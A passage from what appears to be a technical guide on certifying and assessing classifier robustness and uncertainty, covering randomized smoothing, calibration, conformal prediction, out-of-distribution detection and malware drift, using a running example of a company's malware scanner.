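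- The error rate can exceed 5% for a particular class, especially a rare one.
- A particular calibration set can produce a higher rate. In one test the measured rate was 5.8%.
- The guarantee lapses if the original inputs, before any attack, no longer resemble the calibration inputs.
- The 5% is a share of all inputs. If the software approves 56% of them, up to 8.9% of the approved predictions could be wrong in this way.

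The 5% limit applies to the average over all files. Only 0.1% of the electricity company's files are malicious, so the company could approve all of them by mistake and still be far below the limit. A calibration set of 500 randomly chosen files would have about a 40% chance of including a malicious one. The company could calibrate on malicious files alone, but attackers can write new malware that does not resemble them.

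Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the quicker test, for example, to audit large data sets or to decide which inputs need the full certificate. When they ran the full certificate on every input that the quicker test rejected, the procedure took an average of 829 runs per input. The inputs that the quicker test approved still had only the average guarantee.

Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote share from a single run on the input without noise. They subtract a safety margin, set on calibration data, from this prediction before computing the radius. On four sets of small images, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from a vote with 10,000 noisy copies. However, they allowed every method in this comparison an error probability of 25%, while Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%.

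The savings outweigh the work of preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, which the electricity company would reach within a day. But the guarantee requires inputs in use to resemble the calibration inputs, and an attacker's altered input may not. An attacker could look for inputs on which the second network overestimates the vote share. This makes the method more suitable for monitoring than for stopping attacks.

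### Where an ℓ2 radius falls short

Few real attackers limit themselves to a small ℓ2 distance. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 100 levels changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 13.6, more than four times the largest radius in the ImageNet results above.

The certified ℓ2 radius also guarantees only a small ℓ∞ radius, because tiny changes to many values add up to a large ℓ2 distance. For Gaussian noise, Hong and colleagues give the ℓ∞ radius as the ℓ2 radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers changes to each value of only about two thirds of one brightness level. Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, which requires a σ of about 3.2 even with 100,000 unanimous votes. That σ is more than three times the brightness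 range. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which offsets part of this problem.

Noise can also affect classes unequally. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and a network correctly assigns the class "weapon" to everything between −0.5 and 0.5. With σ = 1, only 38% of the noisy copies of an input at 0 stay inside this range, so the majority vote never returns "weapon". With σ = 0.5, the share rises to 68%. A class that occupies a small region can disappear from the predictions while overall accuracy remains high, so testers should report certified accuracy for each class.

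A security system can reduce this problem by dropping the majority rule. An X-ray scanner could stop a bag if at least 10% of the noisy copies show a weapon. If the lower bound on that share is 0.976, the share stays above 10% for changes of up to 3.26σ, whereas it is only guaranteed to stay above half for changes of up to 1.98σ. However, more harmless bags would also reach 10%.

### Smoothing for patches

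Hiding most of the image protects against a sticker or patch better than adding noise does. The software shows the network one narrow vertical band at a time and takes a vote over its predictions for all positions of the band.

Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and each band is 19 pixels wide, with bands at the right edge continuing on the left. There are 224 bands, and a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. As in partition aggregation, each affected vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes proves that no patch of this width can change the answer, whatever it shows and wherever it is. The proof uses no random sampling and takes 224 runs.

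This fits stickers on road signs much better than an ℓ2 radius does. But the network has to recognise objects from about 8% of the image, and two patches far apart can affect twice as many votes. Horizontal bands are better for glasses or a headband, which are wide and short.

### Smoothing for program files

Gaussian noise makes little sense for program files, because their bytes are codes rather than quantities. For example, in programs for common PC processors, the byte values 116 and 117 can stand for opposite instructions, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal".

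A scanner can instead hide random bytes. The noisy copies do not have to work as programs, since the scanner only reads them. Suppose each copy shows every byte with probability $k$ and replaces the rest with a blank marker. If an attacker changes $m$ bytes, a copy hides all of them with probability $(1-k)^m$, and the attack then has no effect on that vote. The majority cannot change if

$$p - \big(1-(1-k)^m\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

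The company wants protection against changes to 50 bytes, which requires $k$ to be below 1.4% even if the vote is unanimous. If the scanner reads 1,536 bytes of each file, each copy would show only about 21 of them, which is very little for recognising malware. Holding every file that at least 10% of the copies flag would allow each copy to show 69 bytes.

Inserted bytes are harder to certify against because they shift everything after them. The closest evidence comes from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who tested a news text classifier with certificates that cover inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Its certified accuracy fell from 91.0% with no edits to 75.2% for two and 14.5% for five. News texts are not programs, but this steep decline suggests that 50 edits are far more than such certificates can cover.

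Dividing a file into blocks and taking a vote among them can also miss malicious code that occupies only one block of a large, otherwise harmless program, because most blocks would correctly vote "harmless".

Smoothing therefore cannot realistically prove that the scanner meets the company's 50-byte requirement. The company could try it for changes of a few bytes. Classifying 100 copies of every file would take 10 million runs a day, or about 116 a second, which may be feasible for a small network. The company would compute certificates only for its 1,000 malicious test files, before each release. It should adopt the smoothed scanner only if the scanner still meets the specification's limits on misses and false alarms.

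## Deciding when a prediction can be trusted

A certificate can prove that small changes will not alter an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. To decide which answers to act on, the electricity company needs to know how likely each one is to be right.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

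$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the correct one and $\hat p$ the stated confidence. Testers check this by sorting predictions on labelled inputs into bins. An invented network with 1,000 predictions might give these results:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
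|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\big|$$

Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.3 percentage points.

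The ECE depends on the choice of bins, especially with a small test set, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* A low ECE can also be worthless. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, point out that a classifier has an ECE of zero if its confidence in every prediction equals its overall accuracy. For example, a scanner that called every file harmless with 99.9% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the company's traffic.

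The company should therefore check calibration near its alarm threshold of about 0.2%. Of 10,000 files to which the scanner assigns that probability, about 20 should turn out to be malicious. If staff find 60, such files are malicious three times as often as the scanner predicts. Yet this error would add only 0.04 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE) for the day's 100,000 files.

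### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer network for CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error of 16.5 points. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by making the network more confident. In one run, the network kept becoming more confident while its loss on test images rose, although its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

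The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a number $T$ before softmax. Scores of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.982. With $T = 2$ they become 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.881.

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose the network produces the scores 4 and 0 for each of 100 such examples and is right on 88. The average loss is 0.498 without scaling and 0.367 with $T = 2$, which is almost exactly the best value. For the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points, and the search for $T$ took a fraction of a second.

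Dividing the scores by $T$ never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the order of the inputs by confidence also stays the same, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one before scaling still does afterwards.

The company's scanner also needs the earlier correction for the base rate. Because the company trained the scanner on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, it should fit $T$ on a similar mixture and apply it before dividing the odds by 999. With $T = 2$, a file is worth flagging only if the scanner's original probability is at least 80%, up from 67%.

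### Calibration after the data change

A temperature that suits one set of inputs may not suit another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises earlier research that found accuracy and calibration get worse under distribution shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent image classifiers whose confidence was too low on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs, ECE without scaling fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks but rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones. Distribution shift raises networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly offset the recent networks' underconfidence.

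Temperature scaling removes that caution, so it can make calibration worse. It increased the ECE of another recent network, EVA, by 1.8 points on images at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for satellite images. With moderate cloud cover, temperature scaling raised one model's ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points because the researchers had chosen $T$ using only clear images.

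Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight image tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a new scanner or a different region. Adding unrelated pictures of textures, equal in number to about a tenth of the calibration set, to that set made single networks better calibrated after such changes but often worse calibrated on familiar data. An operator therefore has to decide which error matters more, and measure calibration again on recent labelled cases.

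### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Developers can also get better confidence estimates from a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. If three networks give a file probabilities of 99%, 95% and 40% of being malicious, the average is 78%, and the disagreement is a reason to inspect the file.

In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks both before and after a shift. The best approach under shift was to apply temperature scaling to each network before averaging their outputs, without using the unrelated pictures.

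A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Developers cannot compute this distribution exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it, draw many sets of weights from the approximation and average the predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

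Whether ensembles of Bayesian or ordinary networks work better seems to depend on the size of the problem. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares them on two small data sets, where each Bayesian member took 8 to 12 times as long as an ordinary one. On one data set, a single Bayesian member had better probabilities and higher accuracy (94.4%) than 8,000 ordinary networks together (91.5%). But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found across several data sets that large ordinary ensembles did better than Bayesian ones on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data.

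*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ordinary ensembles as the method that works best in practice for large networks when the more exact Bayesian methods are not feasible. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one network. The company can easily run five, because 100,000 files a day would mean only about six network runs per second. A battery-powered drone may not have enough computing power for an ensemble.

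### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction lets a network decline to answer and pass the case on. Its coverage is the share of cases that the network decides itself, and its risk is the error rate among those cases:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted cases}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{errors among accepted cases}}{\text{accepted cases}}$$

To draw the risk–coverage curve, a tester sorts the predictions by confidence and accepts only the most confident 1%, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. The curve shows the error rate among the accepted predictions at each step. If the confidence ranking is good, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the overall error rate. A flat curve means that confidence is unrelated to the error rate. If the curve starts high and falls, the most confident predictions are wrong most often.

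Herzog and colleagues drew such curves for Android malware detectors over 30 months, updating the detectors monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. They compared sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score. The typical error rate without selection was 8.1%. The best ranking, from the DeepDrebin detector, reduced it to 4.6% at 50% coverage and 3.9% at 25%. The detector with the highest F1 score, DRMD, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions.

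With any of the sixteen rankings, an analyst who reviewed only the 400 most uncertain apps would have missed more than two-thirds of a month's errors. The rankings also tended to get worse over time. For one score, the chance that a wrong prediction looked more uncertain than a correct one fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Referring uncertain apps to analysts lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen combinations. This can happen when many of the malicious apps a detector correctly flags have low confidence scores, because referring them removes correct detections faster than errors. With identical predictions, one confidence score lowered F1 by 13.3 points and another raised it by 4.1, so a company has to test its confidence score separately from its classifier. The F1 scores exclude what analysts would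 find in the referred apps, so a drop does not show that the whole system would catch less malware.

### An upper bound on error

A labelled held-out set shows how high the risk could be. Suppose the company fixes its confidence threshold in advance, and the network then accepts $n$ held-out cases and gets $k$ of them wrong. The 95% upper bound $b$ on its true risk solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, b^i (1-b)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

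With no errors, the upper bound is the earlier rule of 3/n. With four errors among 2,000 accepted cases, the observed risk is 0.2% and the upper bound is about 0.46%. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses this exact binomial calculation for selective prediction. A simpler formula in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a margin of three percentage points for the same 2,000 cases, which is far too wide for rare errors.

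The bound becomes invalid if the company tries many thresholds on the held-out set and reports the best. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an algorithm that searches for a threshold and still bounds the risk with a chosen probability. A simple correction for ten thresholds is to test each at 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the bound for an error-free sample from 3/n to 5.3/n.

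Overall risk is a poor measure for the scanner because malicious files are rare. The company should instead calculate one bound on the share of malicious files that the scanner passes and another on the share of blocked files that are harmless.

### Pass, block or refer

The company's specification sends every file above the cost-based threshold of 1/501 to staff. The company could add a third outcome and block the most suspicious files without a review. Suppose blocking a harmless file costs 20 times as much as a review, because an employee may urgently need it. Blocking is then cheaper than reviewing when $20(1-p) < 1$, which means a probability above 95%. A day's files might divide like this:

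| Outcome | Probability of being malicious | Files | Malicious files among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Up to 0.2% | 98,902 | 1 |
| Refer to staff | 0.2% to 95% | 1,036 | 39 |
| Block | Above 95% | 62 | 60 |

Automatic blocking would save only about 6% of the reviews, since most alarms are false and few files reach the 95% threshold. The company should still review all blocked files for a trial period. If 20 of 620 are harmless after ten days, the upper confidence bound on the share of wrong blocks is just under 5%. Near-copies from one email campaign would reduce the effective sample size and raise that bound.

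### Split conformal prediction

Unlike the thresholds above, which require accurate probabilities, conformal prediction can work with badly calibrated ones. It outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen average probability, $1-\alpha$.

The method needs a score for how badly a class fits an input. For the class "malicious", the company can use one minus the scanner's stated probability of "malicious". In the split version, it calculates this score for $n$ malicious files that it did not use for training, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position

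$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new file includes "malicious" if the file's score is no higher than the cut-off.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration files and the new file is equally likely. If the new file is malicious and exchangeable with the calibration files, its score is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ scores. (Ties can only help.) The chance that it is among the lowest $k$ is then

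$$\frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 999 malicious files and $\alpha = 0.01$, the cut-off is the 990th score, since 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. A new malicious file falls within the cut-off with probability 990/1,000, or 99%.

A useful 99% guarantee requires at least 99 calibration files. With 99, the cut-off is the highest score, but with 98, the formula sets the cut-off at the 99th score, which does not exist. The only way to guarantee 99% is then to include "malicious" in every set, so the scanner could never pass a file.

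The company can do the same for "harmless". The scanner then passes a file if the set contains only "harmless" and blocks it if the set contains only "malicious". Staff decide if the set contains both classes or neither. Suppose the malicious cut-off is 0.97, so the set includes "malicious" when the stated probability is at least 3%. If the set includes "harmless" up to a stated probability of 60%, staff decide on all files between 3% and 60%.

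An $\alpha$ of 1% for harmless files would allow the scanner to block about 999 of them a day. To limit this to two a day, the company would need an $\alpha$ of 0.002% and about 50,000 harmless calibration files. It receives 50,000 files in half a day, but about 50 would be malicious, and even a few mistaken for harmless ones could determine the cut-off. The company should therefore use conformal prediction to decide which files to pass and keep the 95% rule for blocking.

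### Why malicious files need their own calibration

If the company calibrated the scanner on all its traffic together, the scanner could let every malicious file through and still meet the guarantee. The average certificates for smoothing have the same problem.

Researchers also call the share of sets that contain the true class "coverage", but "set coverage" is clearer. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reports set coverage by class in Elliptic, a collection of Bitcoin transactions. About 10% of the transactions in the test were illicit. With one cut-off for both classes and a target of 90%, set coverage was 90.1% overall but only 68.1% for illicit transactions. After a dark market shut down, set coverage for illicit transactions fell to 8.3% while the overall figure rose to 93.2%, so an operator who watched only the overall figure would have thought the system had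 improved.

A separate cut-off for each class brought the illicit figure to 90.4% at first. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee, which holds for both classes:

$$P(y \in \text{set} \mid \text{true class is } y) \ge 1-\alpha$$

But separate calibration did not protect against change. On Elliptic, set coverage for illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of 15 repetitions, typically three time steps before the shutdown.

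Labelled malicious files are scarce, and the company needs ones that it found without using its scanner, for example through other security tools or incident investigations. The files that the scanner caught all had scores that raised an alarm, so a cut-off calculated from them would be too strict about what counts as malicious.

### An average, not a promise about one file

The 99% is an average over malicious files. Suppose 95% of them belong to old families that the scanner always catches, and 5% belong to new families, whose files it misses 20% of the time. The average miss rate is still the promised 1%. The company could calibrate separately for groups it can identify, such as file types, if it has enough files in each, but it cannot extend this to individual files. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) summarises proofs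 that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 files and the 990th score as the cut-off, the long-term miss rate would exceed 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.6% for about 5%. A company that wants more certainty about its own scanner can choose a higher cut-off, such as the 995th score, which lowers the chance of a miss rate above 1% to about 3%. Four calibration files then lie beyond the cut-off, which matches the four misses that the specification allows in a test with 1,000 malicious files.

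### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different population than the calibration data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme medical example. Researchers calibrated five kidney disease models so that their prediction sets would contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Four models reached that coverage on patients from the original data set, but all five fell below 25% on patients from another source.

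Malware also changes over time. *VX-One* (2026) describes a test on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs sorted by date. The test used a second classifier to distinguish later files from those in the calibration weeks. If the two groups were identical, this classifier would be wrong half the time. It did better, which proved a total variation distance of at least 0.15 to 0.24 in the later weeks. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of files that have any one property. A distance of 0.15 can reduce set coverage by up to 15 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee would fall to 75%, though the actual loss may be much smaller. Failure to separate the groups would not prove that they are the same.

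Weighted conformal prediction corrects for some changes in the data. If PDFs become twice as common among malicious files, each PDF in the calibration set counts double. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), the guarantee holds if the weights are correct. For gradual drift with unknown weights, operators can give recent files more weight, and how much coverage they may lose then depends on how fast the data change. Neither method helps much against a completely new kind of malware, because no calibration file resembles it.

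### Robust conformal methods

An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability by altering a malicious file until its score exceeds the cut-off. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that standard conformal prediction fails under ℓ2-bounded changes to the input.

One remedy is to calibrate on attacked examples. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a test of this on questions with four possible answers. Set coverage returned to the 90.0% target, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 answers. The system decided only 3.6% of the cases itself, compared with 44.6% without an attack, and referred the rest. The defender must also know in advance which attack to expect.

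Robust conformal prediction covers every change in the perturbation set. For each class, the software calculates the lowest score that any permitted change to the received input could produce. It includes the class if this lowest score is within the cut-off:

$$\min_{z \in \Delta(x')} s(z, y) \le q$$

Here $x'$ is the received input, $s$ the score and $q$ the cut-off. If the original input $x$ is among the inputs $z$ and its score for the true class is within the cut-off, the lowest score is too. The true class therefore stays in the set whichever permitted change the attacker made. The method does not protect against changes beyond the limit, or against new malware, because the original input must still be exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

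The sets grow because the software has to allow for the worst permitted change to every input, including harmless ones. In the earlier example, the scanner passes files with a stated probability below 3%. If permitted changes can lower this probability by two percentage points, the scanner can pass only files below 1%, and if they can lower it by three, it cannot pass any files.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* lists several ways to calculate how far a score can move. Verifiers can bound the change, as can Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Randomized smoothing bounds the average score over many noisy copies of the input. Suppose an X-ray scanner passes bags with an average "weapon" probability below 3%. With σ = 0.5 and a permitted ℓ2 change of 0.5, the smoothing formula lowers this threshold to 0.2%, so officers would have to open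 or recheck many more bags.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Earlier smoothing methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the prediction sets reasonably small. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) gets smaller sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies. Its method converts each copy's score into a yes or no and computes a single certificate for the whole procedure. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a version that uses one noisy copy.

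Operators can keep the ordinary sets, rather than use larger ones, and calculate how far coverage could fall under a given attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does this with extra held-out data. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead computes the score only from properties that the attacker's changes do not affect, so the guarantee holds exactly. However, malware authors can change so much of a file that the company's scanner may not be able to recognise it from the remaining properties.

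### Attacks on calibration, confidence and referral

Attackers can also tamper with the calibration set. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes between attacks that remove classes from the prediction sets and attacks that add classes. The second kind can require far fewer planted files. Suppose someone adds ten harmless-looking files, labelled "malicious", to the company's 999 calibration files. The cut-off moves from the 990th to the 1,000th score, which belongs to one of the planted files. The scanner then treats nearly every file as possibly malicious and passes almost none. By contrast, an attacker would have to plant about 1,000 obviously malicious files to double the miss rate from 1% to 2%. The company should control access to its calibration files at least as strictly as access to its training data.

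Small changes to an input can ruin the confidence estimate without changing the predicted class. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made ImageNet classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Their attack worked on softmax confidence, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a network built for selective prediction. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes other attacks that make a network overconfident, underconfident or randomly confident.

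An ordinary robustness test cannot detect these attacks because it counts only changes in the predicted class. Adversarial training may not prevent them either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this training can raise robust accuracy but worsen the confidence ranking, so more errors get past the referral rule. Testers should therefore also plot the risk–coverage curve for attacked inputs.

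If an attacker can change the scanner's outcome for a file from "block" to "refer", a tired reviewer may release it. As with undecided votes in smoothing, an attacker could also overload staff, here by sending 5,000 harmless but slightly suspicious files a day, which would raise daily referrals from 1,036 to about 6,000. The tests should count referrals as well as misses, and the company should decide in advance what happens to files that staff cannot review in time.

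A system's operator can also abuse referral. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), an operator can deliberately make a model uncertain about certain groups of people while its overall performance stays high. At a border gate, the operator could repeatedly send travellers from one group to the manual counter, citing the software's low confidence. The paper proposes a cryptographic-style safeguard that lets an auditor verify that the reported confidence is genuine. A simpler first check is to compare referral rates between groups, though a difference may also come from poor training data.

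## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and changing data

Calibration and conformal prediction rely on new cases resembling the old ones. The electricity company therefore has to detect both individual files unlike anything in its training data and slower changes in its overall traffic.

### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs

Training teaches a network to tell its classes apart, but not to recognise an input that belongs to none of them. Suppose a scanner uses one feature, $x$, and computes a score of $2x$ for "malicious" and $-2x$ for "harmless". Its training files have $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, softmax gives "malicious" a probability of 98.2%. At $x = 5$, far from every training file, the probability is above 99.99999%.

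Deep ReLU networks behave similarly. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in one region where the network is linear, and there the gap between the scores usually keeps growing.

An unfamiliar input can also share features with a known class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) identifies 655 ImageNet validation images that show none of the dataset's 1,000 classes, including one of a concert tuba labelled "French horn".

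### Scores for familiarity

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying unfamiliar inputs. Most detectors leave the network unchanged and score how familiar each input looks. The system refers inputs with low scores to staff.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence of the predicted class. The energy score uses the level of the raw scores as well as the gaps between them. *MM++* (2026) gives it in a form where higher means more familiar, which with a temperature of 1 is

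$$S_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

One file has scores of 6, 1 and 0, and another has scores of 1, −4 and −5. Both have a maximum probability of 0.991 because the gaps between their scores are the same, but their energy scores are 6.01 and 1.01. If familiar files usually have energy scores of about 6, the second file looks unfamiliar. Energy does not help in the one-feature example, where it rises from 2.0 at $x = 1$ to 10.0 at $x = 5$.

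A distance score would detect that file. It compares the network's internal values for an input, usually from the layer before the final scores, with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance to a class is

$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $h$ holds the internal values, $\mu$ is their average for the class, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. If the values vary independently, this means dividing each difference by its standard deviation before computing the ordinary distance. A difference of 2 in a value with standard deviation 1 gives a distance of 2, while a difference of only 1 in a value with standard deviation 0.1 gives a distance of 10. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

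Another version measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training example. According to *CORE* (2026), both versions can fail when there are many internal values, because the estimate of $\Sigma$ becomes unreliable and a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

### Detection on current benchmarks

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. A lower share is better, and guessing would give 95%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detection scores on one vision transformer, Swin-T. NINCO contains images similar to ImageNet's classes, while iNaturalist's plant photographs and the texture images are less similar. The average covers five data sets.

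| Score | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.2% | 37.3% | 60.9% | 57.9% |
| Energy after rescaling internal values (SCALE) | 84.2% | 74.8% | 91.3% | 85.4% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 31.9% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 51.1% | 12.1% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

The paper's new score averages 39.2%. SCALE's poor result here does not mean energy is a poor score in general. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that softmax confidence beat energy on a version of ResNet-50, but energy was better on the smaller MobileNetV3.

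How a network is trained affects its detection of unfamiliar inputs as much as its design does. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. No method was best in every case. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the standard version, and became slightly worse above it. Most versions below that level had undergone adversarial training, so a company that hardens a network this way should measure detection again afterwards.

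The hardest unfamiliar images to detect are those closest to a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the accurate EVA-02 network on 15 data sets, using whichever of 21 detection scores worked best on each. The network accepted as familiar 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO and 65.0% of the 655 images in their own set. Even the best of 30 networks accepted 64.4% of those 655 images. These figures are optimistic, because an operator can't choose the best score for inputs nobody has seen yet.

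Networks that compare images with text did better when given a list of near relatives of each class, though the best still accepted 51.3% of unfamiliar objects. The figure fell to 6.0% when the networks were given the exact names of those objects. Listing likely look-alikes in advance may therefore help a border agency a lot, but an attacker can choose something that is not on the list.

Two further problems make published results hard to transfer. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that combine several scores, using weights fitted on images from the same unfamiliar data sets used for testing. More elaborate combinations improved results on those data sets but not on one left out of the fitting. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detection gets worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as industrial inspection. X-ray images of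 luggage are similarly uniform.

The usual threshold, which rejects 5% of familiar inputs, would also be unworkable for the electricity company because it would refer about 5,000 ordinary files a day. To refer only 100, the scanner would have to accept 99.9% of ordinary files, and it would then accept more unfamiliar ones too.

### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

Any useful detector has to accept familiar inputs that were not in the training set, so it accepts a whole region of possible inputs. If the unfamiliar inputs all fall inside that region, the detector misses all of them. A different detector may reject those inputs, but other unfamiliar inputs could fall inside the region it accepts.

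*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed may differ from case to case, instead of one amount having to be enough for every case.

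This is reassuring for a camera that occasionally records a new kind of animal, but less so for a malware scanner, because attackers choose the unfamiliar files and can test which ones get through.

### How malware drifts

*DRMD* (2025) describes drift in both harmless apps and malware. Developers of harmless apps add new features, and malware authors make their programs look more like harmless ones. New malware families appear, and attackers change their tools. For example, the Android trojan SoumniBot garbles the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components and that many detectors rely on.

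Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured the effect on about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the average results for a neural network:

| Test apps from | F1 score (out of 100) | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.2 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
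| 2016–2017 | 56.6 | 52.0% | 4.0% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.6 | 64.4% | 1.1% |

The network missed far more malware in the last period than in the first, but it flagged fewer harmless apps. An operator who counted only false alarms would have thought it had improved. Results varied widely from year to year. Malware was scarcer in some later years, which by itself lowers F1 but does not affect the miss rate. Haque and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, so the test was probably easier than real use.

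Retraining needs correct labels, which arrive late. *DRMD* cites estimates of up to 10,000 apps submitted to Google's store each day and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. Most labels therefore come from antivirus products, whose verdicts change over time. If these products take a month to recognise a new malware family, they label its samples harmless until then. A company that retrained on those labels immediately would train its scanner to let the family through.

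### Rejecting files that have drifted

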